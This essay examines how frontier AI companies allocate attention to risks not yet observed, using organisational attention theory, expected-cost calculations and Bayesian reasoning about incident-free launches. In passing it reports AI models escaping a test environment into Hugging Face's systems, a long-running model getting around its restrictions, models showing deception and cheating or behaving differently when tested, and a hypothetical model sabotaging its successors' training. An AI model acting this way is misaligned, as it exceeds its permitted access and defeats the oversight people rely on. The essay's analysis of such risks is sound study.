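# How AI companies keep attention on risks that have not yet happened

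## What it means for a company to attend to a risk nobody has seen

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, and each has published a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker NVIDIA. California, New York and the European Union now require one, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced the third version of its own framework.

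Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, stated levels of model ability at which the company needs stronger safeguards. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's staff find these thresholds by tracing the foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then identifying the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways.

The harms are very large. In the first version of its framework, Anthropic (2023) set the bar at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets thresholds for AI that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and for AI that helps well-funded teams develop new ones. It also sets thresholds for AI systems in a position to sabotage the organisations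 that rely on them, and for research automated so fast that it could upset the balance of power between states. Google's list is similar but adds nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

When the companies first wrote these documents, hardly anything on the lists had happened. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. It pointed out that the analogy is imperfect, because the strictest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher AI levels described systems that nobody had built. An unobserved risk is a possible harm that has never occurred, so it has no victims and no incident log. Someone at the company still has to spend time on it that could go to other work.

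### Attention as a scarce resource

In a 1971 essay, reprinted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), the economist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up attention the way rabbits use up lettuce. An organisation with plenty of information therefore runs short of attention and has to ration it. Simon concluded that a new unit reduces the load on everybody else only if it takes in more information than it gives out. This standard is awkward for a safety team, which often produces long documents for busy executives.

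Simon had argued since the 1940s that organisations ration attention through their structure. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and organizations* surveys the work that followed and describes two main ways they do this. Senior people make decisions that narrow what junior people need to consider, and the division of labour gives each person a part of the world to watch. That division also narrows what people notice. A 1958 study by Dearborn and Simon found that industrial executives, looking at a business situation, saw the parts that touched their own department. Accounts also direct attention. In 1954, Simon and colleagues studied the controllers' departments of seven organisations and saw managers use the figures to find problems as well as to judge performance, looking wherever a number was out of line. Managers won't find an unobserved risk this way unless someone has first built a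 measurement for it.

*Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) gives the fullest statement of the idea. A company attends to something when its decision-makers notice it, categorise it, work out what it means, and put time and effort into it. They can attend to "issues", which are the problems, opportunities and threats for which the firm has a category, and to "answers", which are the proposals, routines and projects with which it could respond.

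Ocasio's theory rests on three claims. People act on the few issues and answers they have in focus. Their focus depends more on the situation they are in than on what sort of people they are. The firm arranges those situations through its rules, job positions, resources and the relative standing of its people. Ocasio calls the concrete places where this happens channels, such as meetings, reports and budget requests. In a committee meeting, the standard example, the location, length, agenda and papers on the table all affect which issues come up and how long people spend on them. If a launch review has an item for customer demand and none for misuse, the people in it will probably talk about customers, even those who are very worried about misuse.

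Later research has moved from the amount of attention to its quality. *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, 2024) describes three qualities of attention, which are stability (the focus lasts), vividness (people understand the thing in detail) and coherence (different parts of the organisation focus on the same thing). It reviews a study by Mack and colleagues of American banks from 2002 to 2010, in which banks whose top managers had focused and consistent attention were better able to break with habit and cut their exposure to property loans when the mortgage crisis came. Vividness seems the hardest quality to achieve for an unobserved risk, since the details do not exist yet.

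The theory can become circular. If the only evidence that a firm attended to something is that the firm acted on it, then attention doesn't explain the action. Avoiding this requires breaking "attending to a risk" into its parts.

### Belief, salience, resources and decisions

People who say that a company takes a risk seriously may mean any of four things.

- **Belief.** The company's leaders, if asked, say that the risk is real.
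- **Salience.** The risk comes readily to mind at the moment of decision. This is separate from how likely anyone says it is.
- **Resources.** The company has given people, money or computing power to the risk.
- **Influence on a decision.** The company chooses differently from how it would have chosen had it ignored the risk.

People can easily hold a belief without it being salient to them. Ocasio cites field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. When a stooge dropped litter in an otherwise clean place, passers-by littered less. Simple imitation would have made them litter more, so the better explanation is that seeing somebody break the norm reminded people of a norm they already held.

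A company can also believe a risk is serious and still struggle to commit resources to it. Anthropic, which has made catastrophic risk central to its public identity, says its published safety goals are partly a way to force through work that would otherwise be hard to prioritise and resource. It explains that this work needs sacrifices from several parts of the company and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. A firm with little belief in a risk may still staff a team to work on it because a statute requires one.

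Whether a study influenced a decision depends on whether different findings would have changed that decision. A company that studies a risk, finds it small and launches on schedule has still attended to the risk, provided that a worse finding would have led to a different choice.

OpenAI is an example of a company that believed in a risk without making the corresponding decision. In April 2025, its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* named autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards as abilities that could pose risks of severe harm. It classed them as "research categories", which did not yet meet the company's criteria for formal tracking, and said that work on threat models and tests was under way. OpenAI therefore believed in the risk and had put some resources into it. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into another company's systems. The following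 month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed that the company's monitoring had not covered all the runs in which models used tools. By then, OpenAI had extended the monitoring, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold.

The earlier belief had some effect, since OpenAI had already been monitoring the runs it considered most dangerous. The company also gave a second reason for slowing down, early evidence that its coming model Astra might have crossed the highest cybersecurity threshold. Still, OpenAI had held the belief for fifteen months without widening its monitoring or pausing, and it did both within weeks of the event.

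### How far a risk has shown itself

"Unobserved" covers a good deal of ground, from harms that exist only in an argument to harms that have nearly happened. A rough sorting helps:

- **Never seen.** There has been no instance and nothing resembling part of one.
- **Seen only in precursors.** Events have occurred that share part of the causal path of the harm but stop short of it.
- **In the grey zone.** The developer can no longer show that the risk is low and cannot yet show that it is high.
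- **Observed.** At least one instance has occurred.

The grey zone describes the state of the evidence about a model, while the other classes describe events. A risk can be in the grey zone with or without precursors. The grey zone belongs on the list because, in a company facing this problem, each side of an internal argument can correctly say that the other has not proved its case.

Help with biological weapons is the clearest case. No one has observed a mass-casualty attack that a model made possible. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low. There is no strong argument that the risk is high either, because passing quick tests of knowledge does not show that an amateur could produce a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous,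 and such trials take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish. A risk can therefore remain uncertain for years. The risk of cyberattack became similarly uncertain in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical abilities in Astra.

The risk of an AI agent leaving its test environment has passed through every stage on the list in about three years. In 2023, when this was still an entry in a policy document, Anthropic wrote of the danger of a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". Precursors followed, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports some that came shortly before the July escape. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts the escape itself.

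Lasting loss of human control over AI systems is harder to classify. It has not happened, and whether it has had precursors depends on how one thinks it would come about. According to Axios, OpenAI attributes the models' actions in July to attempts to complete the cybersecurity tests they had been set. Readers who think loss of control requires a model with ambitions of its own may see the escape as a serious security failure and little more. Those who think it would come about through capable systems pursuing ordinary goals past the limits set for them will see the escape as a close precursor. The same event is therefore an observed instance of one harm and arguably a precursor of another, so a risk's classification depends partly on how people describe the harm.

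This case also shows where the sorting stops being useful. With most risks, a company could wait for the first instance, accept the harm, and learn from it. If the loss of control is permanent, the company will have no later decision in which to apply what it learned. Its attention can therefore help only while the risk is still in one of the earlier classes.

### From noticing to deciding

Several steps, usually handled by different people, separate the first person who worries about a risk from the executive who approves a launch. Ocasio takes this point from Joseph Bower's 1970 study of investment decisions in a large American firm, where managers at successive levels defined the situation differently and worried about different parts of it. For a risk nobody has observed, the steps are roughly noticing, interpreting, assigning, funding and deciding. The company can stop attending to the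 risk at any step without anyone arguing that it isn't real.

One such risk is sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend. In the case Anthropic has in mind, a model widely used inside an AI company tampers with the training of its successors or with the evidence on its own safety, making a later catastrophe more likely.

To notice a risk, a company needs a category for it. In 2023 Anthropic had one, under the heading of autonomy and replication, for systems that behave in ways contrary to their designers' intent. Other risks get less recognition. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that one of the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the top 100 companies (8 per cent) acknowledged risks from many AI systems interacting. The experts polled for the study gave such developers primary responsibility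 for that risk. Staff may have noticed risks that their employers do not acknowledge.

Interpreting a risk means deciding what it amounts to for a given model, and a threshold gives a company a convenient place to stop. Under Google's rules, a model that reaches none of the listed levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. This saves a great deal of attention and is reasonable when the verdict is clear. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) described a less clear verdict. The company judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below the threshold for automating AI research, at which its policy then required a full case on misalignment. It added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting harder, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Anthropic could have stopped examining the risk after this close call. It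 continued because it had promised, when it launched its previous model, to write a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

Then the risk needs an owner. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk assessments and a designated officer is responsible for carrying out the policy. Elsewhere ownership is often vaguer. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), an interview study with 35 developers of AI agents, found 15 who described limited ownership of risks that were in another team's components or outside what they saw as their job. They were building products on AI agents, so the finding may not apply to a frontier developer with a dedicated safety staff. But sabotage by a model used across a whole company is the sort of risk that can be left without any team responsible for it.

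Work on an unseen risk must compete with other projects for funding, engineers and machines. Among the same 35 developers, 22 said that mitigation raised engineering costs, and *The Perils of Agency* concludes that risks without a link to business success met more obstacles than encouragement. The expense is large at a frontier developer. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. That is a lot to request for a risk that has never materialised, and it is easy to compromise by monitoring only the worst runs.

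A company can give a risk an owner and a budget and still consider it too late to affect the decision. Jonaityte and Warglien describe the "garbage can" model of Cohen, March and Olsen, in which problems, decision-makers and occasions for choice arise separately and come together partly by chance. In the model, people make many choices before the relevant problem has reached them, which Cohen, March and Olsen call oversight. An example would be a company fixing a launch date before it receives the sabotage assessment. Anthropic tries to prevent this by giving its chief executive and the responsible officer the final say on both the risk assessment and the plans that depend on it. It published its sabotage report for Opus 4.6 after the system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. Outsiders cannot tell from the two documents whether a worse finding would have held back the model.

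## When is it a mistake to give an unobserved risk little attention?

Every step from noticing a risk to letting it change a launch takes people away from other work. A company that stops partway may be making a mistake, or it may be using its staff's time sensibly. The argument for preparing before anyone has seen the harm has four premises:

1. The harm is likely enough to matter.
2. Preparation takes longer than the warning will last.
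3. The harm is hard to reverse.
4. Preparing now is affordable.

The argument depends on all of them. If a company could get ready in a week and would have a year's warning, it would lose nothing by waiting. But preparation can take longer. OpenAI's wider monitoring took weeks to set up after the July 2026 escape, and the biological-weapons trial that Anthropic supported took longer than a generation of models lasts.

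### Putting numbers on the argument

Let *p* be the chance that the risk occurs, *D* the damage that full preparation would prevent, and *c* the cost of that preparation. Let *f* be the share of *D* that the company could still prevent if it started preparing only after the first clear sign.

A company that prepares now pays *c* whatever happens. A company that waits pays nothing if the risk never arrives. If the risk does arrive, the company pays *c* at that point and also suffers the damage it is too late to prevent, which is (1−*f*)*D*. The expected cost of waiting is therefore *p*[*c* + (1−*f*)*D*]. Preparing now is cheaper when *c* is below that figure, which rearranges to:

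*p*(1−*f*)*D* > (1−*p*)*c*

The left side is the expected damage from waiting, and the right side is the expected waste from preparing for something that never happens.

Suppose *p* is 5 per cent, *D* is 100 and *c* is 3. The right side is then 2.85. If *f* is one third, the left side is 3.33 and the company should prepare now. If *f* is 0.9, the left side is 0.5 and it should wait. The table keeps *D* and *c* fixed and varies *f*.

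| Share still preventable after the first clear sign (*f*) | Expected cost of waiting when *p* is 5% (preparing now costs 3) | Lowest *p* at which preparing now is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.15 | 2.9% |
| 1/3 | 3.48 | 4.3% |
| 0.6 | 2.15 | 7.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 23.1% |

Two people can agree on how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and what preparation costs, and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about *f*. *f* depends on how long the warning is and how hard the harm would be to reverse, and much of the dispute about AI risk is about these two things.

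The dispute also depends on the size of the harm, *D*. If *D* is 1,000 instead of 100, preparing now is better even when *f* is 0.9. Somebody who expects an enormous harm therefore only needs to show that some of the damage would still happen after a warning, even a long one. People who reject that conclusion usually dispute the value of *p*.

The sum also leaves out the fact that the company would bear only part of *D*, which is the damage to everyone. It makes waiting look better than it is by assuming that the company recognises the first sign and acts on it at once, and that preparing in a hurry costs no more than preparing early.

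### Learning from use

OpenAI has made the best-known case for a high *f*. Its approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release systems in steps, watch how people use them and fix what goes wrong before releasing stronger ones. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI wrote that it used to expect powerful AI to arrive in one jump. Nobody would then be able to practise on a slightly weaker system, so the only option would be to treat today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI did that with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first held back for fear of misuse. It now expects continuous progress, in which developers learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one.

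This is in effect a disagreement about *f*. If progress is continuous, the first clear sign comes from a system too weak to do the full damage, so *f* is high. If progress jumps, the first clear sign may be the disaster itself. OpenAI says people in the field saw the release of ChatGPT as either a setback for safety or a chance to learn, depending on which kind of progress they expected.

There is evidence for OpenAI's position. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw it get around restrictions in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole course of work and can stop the work. When OpenAI replayed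 a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

*f* was evidently high for that risk in that setting, partly because OpenAI had kept the use small and had people watching.

The escape into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, happened the same month and is harder to interpret. The models that escaped were still in a test environment, and releasing a model in stages doesn't protect against damage the model does before the first stage. A defender of iterative deployment can still say that the harm was limited and that OpenAI responded quickly, as the theory predicts. But OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow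 as the models become more capable.

Steady progress does not guarantee a high *f* either, because the company has to finish preparing between the first sign and the arrival of a model that could do the full damage. If a new generation comes every six months and preparation takes eighteen months, the company will be too late to prevent most of the damage, even if progress is smooth.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's post was strong given its premises, but strongly disagreed with several of them. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to where the post put the burden of proof, arguing that it inclined the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A company following such a rule would act only once *p* is close to 1, so it would always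 release a model when the risk is in the grey zone.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, takes *f* to be zero for that harm. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* concludes that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI until recently, has also called the company's approach reactive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*.

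OpenAI's position is less one-sided than some of this criticism implies. In the same post, OpenAI says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it aims to start work on some of them while they are causing no harm and are far from deployment. How much it will spend at that stage is unclear.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can do this calculation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that well-founded probabilities come either from counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or from an exact model, as poker players do. Neither method is available for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. In the example above, with *f* at one third, the decision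 depends on whether *p* is above or below 4.3 per cent, so estimates ranging from 0.5 to 50 per cent would not settle it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a similar case. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement will show what governments are going to do. The possibility that research could show a speculative risk to be zero is a good reason to study it before spending heavily on it.

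Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that *f* is high, because organisations trust a system with important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. People would therefore discover that a system takes commands too literally long before they gave it any power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some models already show a degree of deception, which could defeat this kind of trial. They regard deception as an important engineering problem that AI also helps developers to detect.

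Their remaining objection concerns *c*, because precautions can themselves do damage. If governments allow only a few companies to build powerful AI, they concentrate power, and a single flaw in a widely used model can affect everyone who relies on it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions based on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than restrictions based on demonstrated ones. Their best example is encryption. The American government restricted its export and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. The courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. An official weighing the policy at the start would have badly underestimated the harm it could do.

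Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to seek evidence rather than wait for it, by funding research on risks, monitoring how people use AI, and treating evidence-gathering as a goal in itself. They also favour "no regret" measures, which help whichever view of AI is correct. These include early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

Much of this is about what governments may impose on others. A company that slows its own work coerces nobody, so the argument from liberty has less force against it, but its customers still lose something. *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* (Linford, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico in October 2026 that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI. On that view, *c* includes all the good that people would have done with a model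 they did not get.

The normal-technology view is weakest where harm does not depend on slow adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can use a new ability without waiting for organisations to adopt it, and they hope better defences will counter this. Their original essay also placed AI's risks mainly in deployment rather than development, but the Hugging Face escape happened before deployment. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that effects that start gradually may not stay gradual.

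Even so, the no-regret measures suggest a third choice besides preparing fully and waiting, which is to spend a little now to raise *f*. Suppose that spending 0.5 on monitoring and on the ability to halt a model quickly raises *f* from one third to 0.9. The expected cost is then 0.5 plus 0.65, or 1.15, compared with 3 for preparing fully and 3.48 for waiting. OpenAI's limited internal use of its long-running model was an example of this approach. This approach would not work for a harm that gives no small first sign.

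### Huang's charge of distraction

If *p* is zero, preparing is a waste whatever the other numbers are. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disputes *p* directly. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about AI's risks to humanity, he called fears of existential threats a "distraction" with no grounding in science. He had already told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*).

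*'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) summarises an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein in which Huang treated the Hugging Face escape as two engineering failures. OpenAI had not isolated its agents properly, and it had not told them clearly which ways of reaching a goal were off limits. Huang said Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification and 20 per cent into design, while most AI labs put 80 per cent into capability. He expects the labs to reverse that balance and thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. He was not asking companies to care less about safety, and said the labs would have to shut down if they really could not contain their experiments.

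He thinks the talk of doomsday distracts from duties that companies already have. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* quotes him arguing that there are plenty of laws and that the authorities should apply them. He told CBS News that such talk could relieve companies of their existing liability. His point is a serious one, because a company that spends its time discussing extinction while its test environments leak has its priorities wrong.

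Huang's figure of zero is much harder to defend. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI destroys society. Huang dismissed that estimate, saying that no science supports it, but no science supports zero either. Huang also recalled that Hinton once advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. That advice shows that Hinton can be wrong about AI, but it is weak evidence against this forecast.

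Liability law also works less well as the harm grows. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs it nothing extra, as Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025). Nvidia, which CBS News valued at $5.3 trillion, makes its money from the chips that AI developers buy. Huang answers that Nvidia's success depends on the industry deploying AI safely. In any case, his rule against shipping a product before it is ready requires somebody to look for failures that have not happened yet.

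### Do speculative harms crowd out present ones?

Other critics worry that talk of future catastrophe draws attention from harms that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2024 article on the website Flux made this criticism of AI companies, questioning why the people who profit from AI were leading the call to worry about its existential risk. It suggested that a hypothetical threat requires them to give up far less than a present harm does.

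In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such crowding out happens among the public. In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, a source of immediate harms or a benefit, then asked how worried they were about different risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

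In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and advises readers to generally assume that claims of this kind of distraction are false.

The experiments are good evidence against a popular claim about public opinion, but they provide little evidence about companies. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said soon after reading a headline. Survey respondents can worry about a second risk without worrying less about the first, while a company has to divide a fixed number of engineers and machines. To find crowding out inside a company, a researcher would need to track how it reassigned staff and computing power when it took up a speculative risk, and whether, for example, the team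 working on biased answers got smaller.

Monitoring that catches an agent breaking out of a test environment may also catch one deleting a customer's files, in which case the same money reduces both a future harm and a present one. But the computing power that OpenAI's new monitoring uses is unavailable for the company's other work.

The charge in Flux is strongest against a company that warns about a risk but spends nothing on it, and weaker against one that holds back its largest training run.

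### When the evidence comes late

Slow evidence is a problem both for those who want more of it before acting and for those who want to act early. The latest International AI Safety Report (February 2026), written by over 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". In the passage quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2026), the experts observe that AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may commit to measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

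The asteroid is a poor guide to AI risk because astronomers settled whether it would hit about seven years before the possible impact, and it did not change while they measured it. AI developers study a model while building its successor. Trout describes AI as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge's 1980 book on the control of technology. The dilemma is that people cannot foresee a technology's effects while it is easy to change, and by the time they know the effects, changing it is expensive.

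Bengio's comments at the launch give some support to each side. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he told Transformer that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that researchers were now seeing early signs of deception and cheating in some models. That evidence came before any catastrophe. But he also said that developers were still improving AI much faster than anyone was learning to manage its risks. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) adds that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. If a model behaves well whenever it is tested, the first clear sign comes later and *f* is lower than the company thinks.

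The dilemma also exposes a gap in the sum above, which assumed that early preparation works perfectly. Suppose the company guesses partly wrong and its early work would prevent only 80 per cent of *D*. With *f* at one third, the benefit of preparing early falls from 3.33 to 2.33, which is less than the expected waste of 2.85, so the company should wait. The early work has to be about 90 per cent effective to be worthwhile. This calculation slightly understates the value of preparing early, because a company that has prepared badly can still react when the sign comes. Still, the risk of guessing wrong is a reason to prefer preparations that would help against many versions of a harm. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, similarly urges governments to build capacity that would be useful in a broad range of scenarios.

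Companies have sometimes acted without waiting for proof. In 2025 several of them released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards provided some protection while the evidence was unclear, and customers could still use the models.

### Choosing among imaginable harms

None of these replies shows that a company should prepare for every harm somebody can describe. If a company faces twenty separate risks, each with a *p* of 5 per cent, a *D* of 100, a *c* of 3 and an *f* of one third, each one passes the test. Preparing for all of them would cost 60, and the expected saving would be slightly under 10. A company with only 12 to spend can prepare for four, so it has to rank the risks, and it makes sense to do so by *p*(1−*f*)*D* per unit of cost.

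OpenAI's stated principle is to deal with each risk according to its impact and how much the company can affect it today. This leaves out how much warning there would be. A smaller risk that would come without warning can deserve attention before a larger one that is likely to appear early in a minor form.

Very large values of *D* cause a different problem. If *f* is one third and *c* is 3, a harm with a one in 100,000 chance of happening and a *D* of one million easily passes the test. Someone could then win an argument about priorities by imagining a worse catastrophe, and a probability that small would be impossible to check. A company therefore needs some condition that a risk must meet before it goes on the list. Google's way of setting its thresholds is one such condition, since staff have to describe how an ability could lead to harm, which gives them something to measure.

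If a company gives little attention to a risk because nobody has traced how the harm would come about, it will neglect some real risks, since some harms happen in ways nobody worked out beforehand. The company can do little about those in advance except watch its models closely and keep the ability to stop them.

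## How a run of uneventful experience lowers concern

A company that watches its models closely builds up a mostly uneventful record of their behaviour. After each launch that goes well, people worry a little less about the next one. This is partly justified, because a clean record is some evidence of safety. But it is weak evidence about rare harms, and weaker still about a model that can do things its predecessors could not.

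### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that every launch of a new model carries an independent 1 per cent chance of a severe incident. The chance of getting through 50 launches without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. If many companies each made 50 launches with that risk, staff at about six in ten of them could truthfully say they had never seen one.

A clean record rules out very high rates of danger. Statisticians usually exclude any rate that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. After 30 clean launches, they can exclude only rates above about 10 per cent (roughly three divided by the number of launches). To lower that limit to 1 per cent, a company would need about 300 clean launches, which would take 50 years at six a year.

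These figures hold only if somebody would have noticed an incident. If monitoring catches half of all incidents, 30 launches with no detected incident are compatible with an incident rate of up to 19 per cent. For the model runs that OpenAI was not monitoring before August 2026, the lack of recorded incidents was not evidence of a low rate.

Bayes' rule shows how far concern should fall after a run of launches without an incident. Suppose a company's staff think it equally likely that the chance of an incident at each launch is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The probability of ten launches without an incident is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, if the chance is 10 per cent, and 0.999¹⁰, or 0.990, if it is 0.1 per cent. After ten such launches, the probability the staff give to the 10 per cent figure should therefore drop from 50 per cent to 0.349 / (0.349 + 0.990), which is 26 per cent. Their estimate of the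 chance of an incident at the next launch should fall from about 5 per cent to 2.7 per cent.

The update is much smaller when the feared danger is rarer. The last column of the table replaces the 10 per cent hypothesis with a 1 per cent hypothesis.

| Quiet launches so far | Belief that the danger is 10%, not 0.1% | Belief that the danger is 1%, not 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 48% |
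| 30 | 4% | 43% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 39% |

Someone who saw a 1 per cent chance of harm at the start should still be nearly as worried after ten launches without incident. A 1 per cent chance is enough to matter if the harm would be very large.

The calculation so far assumes that every launch carries the same risk. Suppose instead that the harm requires an ability that the eleventh model has and the first ten lacked, such as finding a way out of a test environment. The pessimistic hypothesis is now that the danger is 10 per cent for a model with that ability and 0.1 per cent for one without it. Pessimists and optimists then both expect the first ten launches to be quiet with a probability of 0.990. The record gives no reason to prefer either view, so belief that the eleventh model is dangerous stays at 50 per cent.

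Staff seldom know whether a new model has crossed a line of this kind. If they think there is an even chance that the old record applies to it, their belief should be 38 per cent, halfway between 26 and 50. The ten quiet launches should then reassure them half as much as they would if the record certainly applied.

Even when the odds never change, there is a mathematical limit to how well past observations can show the chance of something new. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, studied the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. They proved that no method can estimate this probability to within a fixed percentage in every case without assumptions about the structure of the odds. An AI company has to base such assumptions on something other than its record, such as tests of what a model can do.

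### Learning the odds by trying

People do not usually work through Bayes' rule before a launch. Psychologists have found that people respond to rare events differently depending on how they learned about them. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, opens with the example of vaccination. Parents who look up a childhood vaccine read that about one child in 14,000 has seizures after it. A doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children, almost all without trouble, and may struggle to understand why the parents are anxious.

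In their experiment, published in 2004, 100 students at the Technion in Haifa each faced three of six choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two buttons, could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, and then chose one to play for money.

The choice closest to a safety decision was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who had read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of the 25 who had learned by pressing buttons. Twelve of those 25 had seen the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all twelve gambled. Of the other thirteen, six gambled. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if the button-pressers underweighted rare events.

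Hertwig and colleagues identified two causes. The students stopped early, after a median of 15 presses across both buttons, so many never saw the rare outcome. They also gave more weight to the most recent outcomes, which are unlikely to include a rare event. The payoffs in the second half of a student's presses predicted 75 per cent of final choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half.

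Critics replied that the first cause is statistical rather than psychological, because the students had drawn reasonable conclusions from unrepresentative samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error. If unlucky samples were the whole explanation, a company should be able to fix the problem by giving its executives the correct odds. But in later experiments people knew the odds from the start. Offered a certain loss of 1 or a one in 20 chance of losing 20, they tended to prefer the certain loss at first and switched to the gamble after fewer than five rounds. Executives who are persuaded by a risk report may likewise give it less weight after a few launches without incident.

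*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) calls the effect one of the most robust in research on decisions from experience. Laboratory conditions are still very different from those of a launch review. In the 2004 study, the largest loss was 64 cents, the students decided alone, and the "rare" events had probabilities of between 2.5 and 20 per cent. Experience can also be the better guide. People who decide from a description tend to give rare events too much weight, so the doctor in the vaccination example may well be the better judge. Inside an AI company, staff who write threat models could similarly give rare events more weight than staff who have shipped ten products without incident, even if both groups accept the same figures.

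### Close calls that feel like successes

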